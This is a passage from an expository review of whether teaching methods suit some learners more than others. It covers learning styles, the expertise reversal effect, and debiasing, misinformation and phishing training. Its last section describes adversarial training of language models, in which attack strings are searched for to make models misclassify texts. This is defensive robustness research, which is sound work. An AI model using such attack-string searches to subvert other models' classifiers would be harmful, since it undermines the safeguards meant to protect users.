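The best-known claim of this kind is that people learn better when teaching matches their learning style. In the usual version, visual learners should get pictures, auditory learners should listen, and so on. Teacher-training textbooks often recommend this. Styles differ from the aptitudes above in that researchers usually identify them by asking people what they prefer, and preference can be a poor guide. In Peterson's study, able, anxious students tended to say they liked the unstructured style best, although they learned least from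 it. (The differences in liking weren't statistically significant.)

To justify matching teaching methods to people's styles, researchers need to find a crossover interaction, in which each group does better with the method matched to its style. To test for this, they have to sort people by style, assign them at random to at least two methods, and give everyone the same test.

In 2024, researchers pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matching instruction to learning style improved learning by 0.31 standard deviations on average, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57. This is weaker evidence for learning styles than it seems, because the average can be positive without a crossover, in which each group learns more from a different method. Suppose pictures beat text by 1.0 standard deviation for visual learners and by 0.4 for verbal learners. Matching then helps visual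 learners by 1.0 and harms verbal learners by 0.4. With equal numbers of each, the average benefit is 0.3, even though both groups learn more from pictures.

Only 26% of the outcome measures in the pooled studies showed a benefit from matching for at least two styles. Another 12 studies didn't report enough detail to be pooled, and 25% of those showed a crossover. Even with no real effects, chance would make both differences favour matching 25% of the time when there are two styles, if we count every difference in that direction, however small. The research was also poor, with only 5 of the 21 studies meeting the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government body that rates education research. The researchers concluded that the benefits were too small and too rare to justify the time and money that matching takes.

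### Newer methods and a classroom experiment

Researchers still study interactions. *Working Memory and Instructional Fit* (2025), a review of working-memory research, proposes matching teaching methods to learners' working-memory capacity. This proposal at least starts from a trait that researchers can measure with a test and a reason the trait should matter.

Edelsbrunner and colleagues think statistical methods are part of the problem and suggest three alternatives to the standard equation. Additive models replace its straight lines with flexible curves, which fit data with ceiling effects better. Bayesian multilevel models can use prior expectations to get more information from small samples, while allowing for differences between school classes. Latent profile analysis sorts learners into groups with similar combinations of aptitudes, which is useful if, say, ability matters only in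 combination with anxiety.

All three methods have drawbacks. Flexible curves take more data to estimate, prior expectations can be wrong, and sorting people into groups discards some of the differences between them. None can make up for a sample that is far too small.

Another way to improve the odds is to predict which learners an aid should help, and why. Hofer and Reinhold (2025), in *Scaffolding of learning activities*, did this with 332 sixth-graders in Germany who were using tablets to learn to place fractions on a number line. The lessons built on an analogy with rectangles divided into equal parts, followed by repeated practice. Each pupil was randomly assigned one of three aids or none. The first was an animated version of the analogy, which should help children who struggle to picture the relationship. The second adjusted the difficulty of the practice tasks to each child's performance,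 which should help those with little interest or confidence in maths. The third explained typical mistakes.

In vocational schools, the animation made up for lower reasoning and spatial ability, and the adjusted difficulty seemed to make up for lower interest. In academic-track schools, none of the aids made much difference. Hofer and Reinhold expected this kind of compensation, which makes the vocational-school results more credible than interactions found by searching the data afterwards.

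The results still need to be replicated. If the four groups were about equal in size, and the two types of school were too, each comparison involved only about 40 pupils per group. The study also measured six characteristics of each child, which, with three aids and two types of school, makes 36 possible interactions. One or two of these would look significant by chance. If the results hold up, they fit the upper half of the curve that Kühl and colleagues propose, where the animation helps children who can follow it but would struggle without it, and the most able can manage with a still picture.

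## Why guidance that helps beginners can fail experts

Prior knowledge can also affect which teaching method works best. It is easier to study than general ability, because researchers can teach people a subject and check whether the method that suited them before still does. They can't make people more intelligent for an experiment. The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps beginners can stop helping, or can harm, learners who already know the subject. Cronbach and Snow had found that structured teaching most helps learners with less general ability, whereas the expertise reversal effect depends on knowledge of the subject.

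### Working memory and stored knowledge

The usual explanation is cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller and others based on the limits of working memory. Anything learned as a unit takes up only one place in working memory. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives the example of someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 and so can easily work out 25 × 25 × 4 in their head.

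Stored knowledge also helps people decide what to pay attention to and what to do next. Kalyuga (2007) argues in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* that beginners lack this knowledge, so they have to search for an answer by trial and error. The search takes up most of their working memory, so they may learn little even if they find the answer. Guidance from a teacher can substitute for the missing knowledge and make the search unnecessary.

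Guidance becomes a problem when the learner already has the knowledge it was meant to replace. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, used a problem about an aquarium in which a 5-volt battery powers a pump (20 ohms) and a light (40 ohms) wired in parallel. Students had to find the total resistance in three steps:

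1. Divide the voltage by each resistance to get the two currents, 0.25 and 0.125 amps.
2. Add the currents to get 0.375 amps.
3. Divide 5 volts by 0.375 amps to get about 13.3 ohms.

A beginner who sees these steps written out can concentrate on why they work. A student who knows the standard formula can go straight to 1/(1/20 + 1/40), which also gives 13.3. If the course makes that student study the three steps anyway, the student has to work out how the steps relate to the formula, which takes up working memory that could have been used for something new.

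Cognitive load theorists distinguish intrinsic load, the effort that the material itself demands, from extraneous load, the effort wasted because of how a course presents the material. Both depend on the learner, so following the three steps is intrinsic load for the beginner but extraneous load for the student who knows the formula.

### Trainees before and after training

Kalyuga, Chandler, Sweller and colleagues tested the theory on trainees in technical trades. They compared two ways of teaching a narrow task, gave everyone the same intensive training, and then compared the two methods again on more complex tasks of the same kind. They chose narrow tasks so that a few weeks of training would make a noticeable difference.

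In one experiment, 17 trainees learned to write equations for relay circuits, which are controlled by electrically operated switches. Some studied worked examples, which show every step of the solution. The others designed their own circuits with an on-screen template and then wrote the equations for them. At first, the trainees who studied worked examples did better by 0.69 standard deviations. Everyone then took the same training sessions, which included both examples and problems. When the researchers compared the methods again, the trainees who designed their own circuits did better by 0.33 standard deviations.

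With only 17 people, each of those figures has a margin of error of about one standard deviation either way. Kalyuga and colleagues reasonably concluded only that the advantage of worked examples had disappeared.

A companion paper from the same year compared worked examples with ordinary problem-solving. Kalyuga and colleagues reported that inexperienced apprentices learned more from worked examples, and that problem-solving was better once they had more experience. Results in both of the paper's experiments shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but neither experiment showed the full reversal within one group of trainees. In the first, on programming relay circuits, the advantage of worked examples shrank from 0.90 to 0.23 but didn't become a disadvantage. In the second, on writing equations, the trainees already knew something about the task, and problem-solving was slightly ahead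 from the start.

*Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction* (2000) provides better evidence for a full reversal. Inexperienced apprentices learned to use a type of engineering diagram, which they saw on its own, with printed text, with a spoken explanation, or with both. The group given the spoken explanation alongside the diagram did better than the group given only the diagram, by 1.18 standard deviations. After further training, Kalyuga and colleagues compared these two versions again, and the diagram on its own was better by 0.62 standard deviations.

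| Methods compared | Advantage of the first method before training | Advantage after training |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples or exploration (equations) | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Worked examples or problem-solving (programs) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples or problem-solving (equations) | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Diagram with spoken explanation or diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |

The first comparison of the diagrams covered 30 apprentices and the second covered 38, so the groups weren't identical. But in groups of that size, a total change of 1.80 standard deviations is unlikely to be due to chance.

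These experiments have an important advantage over most research on prior knowledge, because the researchers changed what the trainees knew, and a few weeks of training is unlikely to have changed their general ability. The more complex tasks in the later stages can't easily explain the results either, because they should make guidance more useful. But everyone took the training, so something other than knowledge may have changed too. For instance, the trainees may have become tired of having everything explained to them.

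### The same problems in a different order

Reisslein and colleagues tested the idea on 185 students in introductory engineering courses at Arizona State University. They used a 12-question pretest to sort them into low and high prior knowledge, then randomly assigned them to one of three versions of a computer lesson on electrical resistance. In one version, students studied a worked example and then tried a similar problem. In another, they tried the problem before seeing the example. In the third, each successive solution left out more of its final steps, and students filled them in. Every version had the same content and left 12 steps for the student to solve.

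Overall, no version was better than the others. But students with low prior knowledge did better by 0.33 standard deviations when the example came first, and those with high prior knowledge did better by 0.37 when the problem came first. In groups of equal size these differences nearly cancel out, so a college that looked only at averages would have concluded that the order made no difference.

Neither difference would be convincing alone, since each comes from only about 60 students. The researchers had also predicted that the version with disappearing steps would suit beginners, but beginners did slightly better with complete examples followed by problems.

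### The 2025 meta-analysis

A 2025 meta-analysis of expertise reversal by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 60 experimental studies with 176 effect sizes and 5,924 participants, according to Malamed's *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*. Learners with low prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with high support than with low support. Learners with high prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations worse with high support, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*.

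This is a crossover interaction, so no rescaling that keeps the scores in order could remove it.

The two figures also give a rough idea of what to do with a mixed class. If a share p of the class has low prior knowledge and everyone gets the same lessons, the average advantage of high support is

0.505·p − 0.428·(1 − p)

This is zero when p is about 0.46, so high support gives the better average if the proportion of beginners is above that, and low support does if it is below. When half the class are beginners, the average advantage of high support is only 0.04. Giving high support to the beginners and low support to the rest would raise the average by another 0.21.

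The calculation assumes that a teacher can tell who counts as a beginner, which is often difficult. Learning and the Brain points out that knowledge and support both vary by degrees. A student in the high-knowledge group in one study might be in the low-knowledge group in another, so the averages don't show how much a student has to know before guidance becomes harmful.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools. Malamed adds that helping beginners made more difference than withholding help from experts. Too much guidance is therefore probably safer than too little when a teacher is unsure how much a class knows.

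The evidence that guidance harms knowledgeable learners is also less consistent than the evidence that it stops helping them. In Kalyuga's earlier review, the method that suited beginners was worse for more knowledgeable learners in 39 of the 48 comparisons with figures for both groups. But many of those comparisons come from the same experiments, and the review covered research associated with the effect, so studies that found nothing may be missing. Several of the reversals were also too small to be statistically significant. In an experiment on learning to use a database program, for example, worked examples helped beginners by 0.91 and set back more knowledgeable students by 0.31, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the second effect from zero.

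### Redundancy, motivation and lost practice

According to cognitive load theory, guidance harms knowledgeable learners because it is redundant and they can't easily ignore it. Some of the best evidence comes from a study of Shakespeare readers by Oksa and colleagues, described by the Chartered College of Teaching. Readers saw either plain extracts from a play or extracts with a modern translation and explanatory notes between the lines. The notes helped beginners, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. Experts who had the notes said the task took more mental effort, apparently because they kept checking the notes against their own interpretations.

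Other experiments also found that knowledgeable learners rated guided versions as more demanding. This fits the theory, but the ratings are only indirect evidence about working memory, because people may rate a lesson as demanding when they are bored or annoyed by it.

Boredom could even be the main cause. Learning and the Brain describes an explanation based on self-determination theory, according to which people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and free to make their own choices. Guidance makes beginners feel more competent, but it may make experts feel they have no freedom.

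A study by Nückles and colleagues of psychology students who kept learning journals gives this some support. Some of the students received prompts to help them write, which improved their learning early in the semester. In the second half, students who still received prompts were less motivated and put in less effort than those who never had, but they didn't learn less. The study therefore shows that unnecessary guidance can reduce motivation, but not that this leads to worse results. The two explanations are compatible, since Kalyuga suggests that unnecessary mental effort may itself discourage learners.

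A simpler possibility is that guidance takes up time that advanced learners could spend practicing. Reisslein and colleagues cite a theory by Anderson and colleagues in which people learn a skill in four overlapping stages. Beginners rely on specific examples, then start to form general rules. By the third stage they mainly need practice to become faster and more fluent. If so, examples could be a poor choice for advanced learners because they leave less time for practice, even if they don't interfere with anything.

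Lost practice could explain many of the results for worked examples, but it doesn't explain the diagram experiment well. The explanation played while the apprentices looked at the diagram, so it didn't obviously replace any practice. Redundant information should do most harm when it is hard to ignore, as this explanation was. But silence may also have left the apprentices freer to think actively about the diagram. McNamara and colleagues offered a similar explanation in a study of science texts. Knowledgeable readers did better on problem-solving and inference questions when the text left more unexplained. On questions about what the text said, even these readers did better with the fuller version.

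The cause affects what the company should do about its email class. If the explanations are redundant for experienced staff, or if those staff feel they have no choice, making the explanations optional should help. If they mainly need practice, the company would also have to give them harder emails to sort.

### How far the finding extends

"Expert" means much less here than it usually does. Kalyuga defines expertise as fluency in one specific kind of task, so even a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. In Reisslein and colleagues' experiment, the pretest that identified the more knowledgeable students included questions such as what an electric current is. These studies therefore provide little evidence about professionals with decades of experience.

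Much of the evidence also comes from subjects where problems have clear solutions, such as circuits, algebra, computer programs and spreadsheets. Worked examples are easy to write when the correct steps are known, but harder to write for tasks like judging a historical source or recognising a new kind of fraud, where a fixed set of steps could mislead beginners. The smaller effect in languages and the humanities suggests that the results for circuits may not fully apply to other subjects.

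These studies don't always separate prior knowledge from general ability either. In one experiment on reading with a glossary, the beginners were fifth-graders and the experts were university students, who differ in far more than vocabulary. Another study divided its students using a knowledge test combined with an intelligence test. The experiments that trained the same people are more informative about knowledge itself, but they are few and small.

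Researchers also have some freedom in deciding what counts as guidance and who counts as a beginner. In a study that taught students how a pump works, the animated version gave more support and mainly helped those with little prior knowledge. In Kalyuga's own study of transforming graphs, students with little prior knowledge did better with still pictures, and those with more did better with an animation. Kalyuga's explanation, that animations disappear too quickly for beginners to process, is plausible. But if either version can suit beginners, the theory is hard to test unless researchers decide in advance which version should take less effort.

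Seufert had students learn from scientific text and pictures, with or without help in connecting the two. The students who knew least couldn't use the help because they lacked the basic concepts. The middle group benefited, and the most knowledgeable did slightly worse with it, though not significantly. Kalyuga counts the middle group as the beginners, which makes the result an expertise reversal. With all three groups included, the result looks more like the curve that Kühl and colleagues proposed, in which an aid helps people in the middle most.

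### What happens when everyone takes the same course

The expertise reversal effect concerns which of two methods works better for learners at a given level of expertise. It doesn't mean that experts learn less than beginners, or that guidance makes them forget what they know. The Chartered College of Teaching notes that experts usually still score higher than beginners with either method, even when the reversal is complete.

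Suppose the company tries two versions of its email class. The guided version explains every step of checking a message, and the practice version mostly asks staff to sort difficult emails and tells them which ones they got wrong. The results might look like this:

| Version | New staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | 50% to 75% | 80% to 88% |
| Practice | 50% to 62% | 80% to 93% |

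The guided version works better for new staff (75% versus 62%) but worse for experienced staff (88% versus 93%). This pattern is called the expertise reversal effect. Experienced staff improve with either version and finish ahead of new staff in both.

But the version the company chooses determines who gains more. In the guided version, new staff gain more than experienced staff on all three measures: 25 points versus 8 in raw gain, 0.5 versus 0.4 in normalised gain, and 1.10 versus 0.61 in log-odds. In the practice version, experienced staff gain more on all three: 13 points versus 12 in raw gain, 0.65 versus 0.24 in normalised gain, and 1.20 versus 0.49 in log-odds. Evaluators would find compensation in the guided version and magnification in the practice version, although the people and their ability to learn were the same.

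So if everyone takes the same course, who gains most should depend partly on the level it was designed for. A course for beginners should tend to narrow the gap, and one that assumes a lot of knowledge should tend to widen it. Kalyuga says that most teaching materials are written for beginners by default, which would favour compensation. The near-zero average relationship between prior knowledge and normalised gain could result from mixing courses designed for different levels, though many other mixtures would produce the same average.

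A long course can also stop suiting the beginners it was designed for. As they learn, the detailed explanations that helped them in the first week may hold them back by the tenth. Teachers can gradually remove the guidance, but the right pace depends on the learner. In Reisslein's 2005 dissertation, engineering students who knew little about circuits did 1.30 standard deviations better when worked steps disappeared slowly than when they disappeared twice as fast. Students who knew more did 0.47 standard deviations worse at the slow pace.

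Nückles and colleagues solved this problem by withdrawing the journal prompts at a different pace for each student, depending on how well the student had done so far. These students did better than those who kept the prompts throughout. But students on an adaptive course don't all receive the same training, so any difference in their gains reflects the teaching they received as well as their aptitude.

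## Who gains from training to resist deception, manipulation and bias

Defensive training is meant to make a person or a model harder to deceive, manipulate or exploit. The company's email class is one example, and other courses teach people to recognise false news or avoid common errors of reasoning. Many studies have measured whether such training works on average, but very few have tested whether it works better for some people than for others. The most informative test, on phishing (fraudulent messages designed to steal passwords or money), found larger gains among people who were worse at spotting phishing to begin with. But it did not measure general ability, and regression to the mean probably explains part of the difference.

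### Why ability alone gives little protection

Intelligence gives people only limited protection from bias. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, report that it correlates at about 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, so it accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variation in scores. Among university students, intelligence has almost no relation to some biases, such as myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports one's own opinions.

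Some errors happen because people don't stop to check. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer is 5p, but many people say 10p, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard. These students can do the arithmetic, but they accept the first answer that comes to mind.

Other errors come from missing knowledge. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a virus, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. When people are asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the virus, they most often say 95%. The answer is about 2%, because for every infected person who tests positive, about 50 healthy people do too. The problem is hard to solve without knowing that the answer depends on how rare the virus is.

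To avoid a bias, a person therefore has to know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and hold back the intuitive answer long enough to work out the right one. *The Cognitive Science of Rationality*, an essay on this theory, calls such rules "mindware". General ability mainly helps with the last step, so it makes little difference to people who don't know the rule or don't notice that it applies. Experiments support this. When experimenters tell students to ignore their beliefs and judge only whether an argument is logical, abler students do better. When students rate arguments about abortion without that instruction, the abler ones are just as biased as the rest.

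A simple model shows what this implies for training. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is

P = r·s

where r is the chance that a person knows the rule and notices that it applies, and s is the chance that they then carry it through. Let s be 0.9 for an abler person and 0.6 for a less able one, and suppose training raises r to 0.8 for both.

| Before training | Abler person | Less able person |
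|---|---|---|
| Both usually miss the rule (r = 0.2 for both) | 18% to 72% | 12% to 48% |
| The abler person usually applies it already (r = 0.7 and 0.2) | 63% to 72% | 12% to 48% |

In the first case, training gives abler people an advantage that ability alone didn't, and the gap grows from 6 points to 24. In the second, abler people have little left to learn, and the gap shrinks from 51 points to 24. The choice between raw gain, normalised gain and log-odds doesn't change who gains more in either case. So Stanovich and West's account predicts that training will widen the gap only for rules that abler people don't already use.

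Some indirect evidence suggests that the steps depend on each other. Klaczynski (2014), in *Heuristics and biases*, found that numeracy, general ability and reflectiveness interact in predicting how well people reason. But the study measured the existing skills of 216 undergraduates and didn't train them.

Another assumption of the model is that trained people still have to hold back a wrong intuition, which may not be true. Boissin, De Neys and colleagues (2021) explained the solution to the bat-and-ball problem to participants, then asked them to answer each new problem twice, first under time pressure while keeping something else in mind, and again after time to think. The results gave some support to the idea that training can make the right answer come to mind first. If it does, ability should matter less after training. If s rose to 0.95 for both people in the first row of the table,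 both would end up at 76%, and the less able person would gain slightly more.

### Discrimination and suspicion

After the email class, staff may catch more fraudulent emails without being any better at telling them from genuine ones, because they have simply become more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

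c = −½·(z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of fraudulent emails that a person flags, F is the share of genuine emails that they flag by mistake, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. d′ measures discrimination, the ability to tell fraudulent emails from genuine ones. c measures how much evidence a person needs before calling an email fraudulent, so a lower c means more suspicion.

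Suppose an employee flags 60% of fraudulent emails and 10% of genuine ones before a training class, and 80% and 24% after it. d′ has barely changed, from 1.54 to 1.55, while c has fallen from 0.51 to −0.07, so the employee catches more fraud almost entirely because they flag more emails of both kinds. If one email in 100 is fraudulent, the employee now catches two more frauds per 1,000 emails and wrongly flags about 139 more genuine messages.

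This can distort comparisons between learners. If a test contains only fraudulent emails, the staff whom the class made most suspicious will seem to have learned the most.

### Training against reasoning biases

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) describes some of the best-known debiasing training, in which people played a computer game or watched a video once. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that in the first experiment, the game reduced three biases by about 46% immediately and 35% over the long term, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. The biases included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a second experiment, the game reduced three other biases by 32% immediately and 24% over the long term, compared with 25% and 19% for the video. These averages don't show who benefited most.

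Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, came closer to answering the question because they collected several measures of ability from the 182 business students they trained at HEC Paris. The students spent 80 to 100 minutes on a game about a missing neighbour, with feedback on their own biases and practice problems. Some time later, in an ordinary course, they worked on a case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, in which they had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. Students could see that the engine would almost certainly fail only if they compared two separate graphs.

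Of the trained students, 58.8% wrongly decided to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 students who had not yet had the training. The odds of racing were 0.55 times as high after training (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.92). Students chose their own training dates, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. The trained students scored higher on a three-question test of reflection (2.44 versus 2.18). But the difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for reflection and grades, and also for scores on the GMAT, a business-school admission test, among the students who had them. It also remained among students who trained within a day before or after the case.

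None of the ability measures predicted the decision to race. That doesn't show that abler students gained as much as the others, because controlling for ability doesn't test whether the effect of training depends on ability. Even a direct test would be imprecise: if we split the students into equal halves by ability, the estimated difference in the effect of training between the halves would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, which is larger than the average effect of 13 points.

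Withdrawing from the race was both the right decision and the cautious one, so students would also have done better if the game had only made them more doubtful. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, whether they chose to race or withdraw. Sellier and colleagues' analysis of the students' written arguments suggests that less one-sided reasoning explains the improvement, which is some evidence against caution alone. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have tested this better.

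Other researchers have replaced the long game with a short explanation of the right answer. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues trained 147 French speakers on three kinds of reasoning problem to see whether earlier results with English speakers would hold. In *Successive Debiasing Trainings Enhance Learning*, Franiatte, Boissin and De Neys (2023) note that not every biased reasoner in such studies improved, and they tested whether repeating the training helps. The people who didn't improve may have been less able, distracted, unconvinced or unlucky, and only an analysis by ability could distinguish these explanations.

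### Training against false news

In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people tips for spotting false news and asked them to rate the accuracy of headlines. The tips improved discrimination between mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in a nationally representative US sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India, but had no measurable effect in a sample from a largely rural part of northern India.

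This looks like magnification, with more educated people gaining more, but the samples also differed in social media use. People in the rural area used it far less, so tips about online news may have had little to do with what they normally read. Knowledge of the medium could explain the result just as well as general ability could.

Finding a significant effect in one sample but not in another also doesn't show that the effects differ. Suppose tips improve discrimination by 0.20 in one group, with a standard error of 0.05, and by 0.10 in another, with a standard error of 0.07. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 0.10, with a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.07²), or about 0.09, so the two effects could easily be equal.

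The tips made people better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, but also more suspicious of both. People rated mainstream headlines as less accurate after seeing the tips, though the drop was smaller than for false headlines.

Inoculation games try to build resistance to misinformation by letting players use its tricks themselves. In *Bad News*, for example, the player runs a fake news site. *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) reports that the roughly 15,000 players in its study improved regardless of education or cognitive style. This is weak evidence that all groups benefit equally, because the study had no control group, the players had chosen to take part, and every group can improve even if some improve much more than others.

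It's also unclear what the players learned. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, used signal detection theory to reanalyse five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. When the true and false items were comparable, the games didn't make players better at telling them apart, only more likely to call any item false. If that is right, comparing the gains of more and less educated players would mostly show which group the games had made more suspicious.

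### Small average effects at work

Employers can test phishing training on staff who don't know they are being tested, and the results have been disappointing. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned employees of a US financial technology firm to a lecture with a quiz, the same lecture with interactive exercises, or no training. Each of the 12,511 employees who completed the study later received one simulated phishing email. Training made no significant difference to how many people clicked the link (p = 0.450) or reported the email (p = 0.417). The email's difficulty mattered much more, with 7.0% clicking on easy ones and 15.0% on hard ones.

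The study gives much firmer evidence about the exercises than about training in general, because the untrained group had only 462 people. If about 10% of employees click, the comparison between trained and untrained staff has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed the effect of training that prevented a quarter of all clicks. The two trained groups had about 6,000 people each, so the margin of error for comparing them is only about 1 point.

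The results for reporting changed as the sample grew. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an earlier report on about 4,000 employees, Rozema and Davis (2025) found that people who did the exercises reported phishing 37% more often than the baseline group and 25% more often than people who only had the lecture.

A small average effect could hide a large benefit for some employees, or a benefit for some and harm to others. Rozema and Davis found no evidence that the value of the exercises depended on how difficult the email was, but this doesn't show whether it depended on how skilled the employee was. A single email per person is also a very poor measure of skill, because most people don't click on any given phishing email, whether or not they are good at spotting them.

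### Lasting differences and learning

Employers often notice that the same people keep clicking on phishing links even after training. Lasting differences between people can produce this pattern even if everyone learns from the training, so it doesn't show that weak employees can't learn.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large US university, covering 19,341 employees. Anyone who clicked a link immediately saw a page of advice. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't.

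Suppose 15% of staff click on 35% of phishing emails, everyone else clicks on 8.5%, and these rates never change. People who clicked last time are more likely to be frequent clickers, so they will click again about 20% of the time, compared with about 11% for the rest. That is close to what happened at the university, even though nobody in the example learned or got worse.

Hydari and colleagues adjusted statistically for lasting differences between employees, and for the fact that an employee's earlier behaviour determines whether they see the advice. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the page still raised the chance of clicking next time, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The unadjusted gap was 10.8 points, so lasting differences and other background factors account for roughly a third to seven-eighths of it. They conclude that these factors account for most of the gap,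 which is likely but not certain, given how wide the range is.

The increase of 1.4 to 7.1 points combines the effect of clicking with the effect of the advice, so it doesn't show that the advice does harm. Pages that encouraged people to report phishing, or that dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, largely eliminated the increase. However, employees who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that making a mistake without consequences may embolden people.

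This kind of training can't show whether skilled or unskilled employees would gain more from the same lesson, because only those who click receive it. Repeated clicking is also poor evidence that someone is slow to learn, since an employee can improve a lot and still click more often than most.

### Phishing training by starting skill

Schöni, Roch and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Match*, tested directly whether people with less skill gain more from training. They recruited 342 adults online and measured their skill at dealing with phishing using a questionnaire, a short quiz and a task sorting 12 emails into genuine and fraudulent. They then divided participants by score into low (82 people), medium (157) and high (103) groups. Everyone sorted another 12 emails after training.

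Schöni and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three arms:

- In the personalised arm, low scorers got educational videos, an interactive quiz and reminders. Medium scorers got the quiz and reminders, and high scorers got only reminders.
- In the random arm, people got one of those three packages regardless of their score.
- In the videos-only arm, everyone watched the same videos.

The researchers predicted in advance that low scorers would improve most. The share of phishing emails caught rose 18 percentage points more among low scorers than among high scorers (confidence interval 4 to 32). But this estimate seems to come from the personalised arm, where low scorers received much more training than high scorers, so it is not evidence about what happens when everyone gets the same training.

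The videos-only arm is a fairer test. We can work out each group's average results there from the regression coefficients that Schöni and colleagues published:

| Starting skill | People | Phishing emails caught | Genuine emails accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23 | 52.3% to 74.7% | 79.6% to 73.8% |
| Medium | 38 | 72.1% to 78.2% | 88.6% to 78.4% |
| High | 28 | 78.7% to 83.4% | 84.8% to 79.0% |

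After training, the share of phishing emails caught rose by 22.4 percentage points among low scorers and 4.7 points among high scorers. The difference is 17.7 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 33 before any correction for multiple tests. Low scorers also had the higher normalised gain (0.47 versus 0.22) and the larger gain in log-odds (0.99 versus 0.31). This looks like compensation on all three measures, though high scorers still finished ahead.

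However, all three groups also became more suspicious of genuine emails. Calculated from the group averages, d′ (a measure of how well people tell phishing from genuine emails) rose from about 0.89 to 1.30 for low scorers but fell slightly, from 1.82 to 1.78, for high scorers. The low scorers seem to have become both more suspicious and better at telling the emails apart, while the high scorers only became more suspicious. These figures are very rough because the groups were so small, but they show that counting only the phishing emails people catch can be misleading.

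Training doesn't always make people more suspicious of genuine emails. In the personalised arm, people caught 19 percentage points more phishing emails on average, while their accuracy on genuine emails hardly changed (by less than 1 point, confidence interval −4 to 5).

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem, because Schöni and colleagues formed the groups partly from the same 12-email task they used to measure improvement. If half of the 12 emails were phishing, luck alone would shift a typical person's detection rate up or down by nearly 19 points. The score used to form the groups also included a quiz and a questionnaire, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study had no untrained group to show how much low scorers would have improved without training.

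The similar results in the two arms are another reason to doubt that training was the main cause of low scorers' larger gains. Low scorers gained 18.7 points more than high scorers in the personalised arm and 17.7 more in the videos-only arm. If training were the main cause, we might expect a bigger difference in the personalised arm, where low scorers received three kinds of training and high scorers only reminders. The similarity suggests a cause common to both arms. This could be regression to the mean, but the videos may also have taught low scorers most of what they needed, with the rest of the training adding little. The comparison has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so it can't settle whether training was the main cause.

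An earlier study of 96 people by some of the same researchers also found larger gains in the groups that started with less skill. But it too gave different training to different groups, so it doesn't resolve the problem.

Schöni and colleagues also found that people whose training package matched their starting skill gained 1.03 points more on the overall proficiency score than people whose package didn't (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.70). This fits the expertise reversal effect, as does one high scorer's complaint that the videos were tiresome because they assumed so little knowledge. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. In the planned comparison, the personalised arm did not do significantly better than the random arm, perhaps because about a third of people in the random arm got the matching package by chance.

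All of these comparisons are about prior skill. Schöni and colleagues also considered education, a rough indicator of general ability, but adding it to their model didn't improve the fit (p = 0.81). Education too was only a control variable, so this result doesn't show whether it affected how much people improved. The data are public, so other researchers could test that.

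## What happens when models of different sizes get the same adversarial training

To test whether abler learners gain more from defensive training, researchers can train a small and a large version of the same AI model on equal numbers of attacked examples. This is more direct than testing people. In the most thorough test so far, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but all sizes improved at similar rates from different starting points. With other defences, larger models gained more in some experiments and smaller ones in others.

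### Rounds of attack and training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adversarially trained two families of language models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion. The researchers first used 20,000 ordinary examples to teach each model to sort texts into two categories. In one task the model told spam from genuine email, much like the staff in the email class. In others it judged whether a film review was positive, or which of two chatbot conversations was more harmless.

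Adversarial training then proceeded in rounds:

1. The researchers attacked the current version of the model by adding a short string to ordinary texts and searching for strings that made the model misclassify them.
2. They added 200 of these attacked texts to a growing pool.
3. They trained the model on 1,000 examples with the correct labels, drawn partly from the pool and partly from clean texts. They favoured attacked texts that were recent or that the model still got wrong.
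4. They saved a copy of the model for testing and started again.

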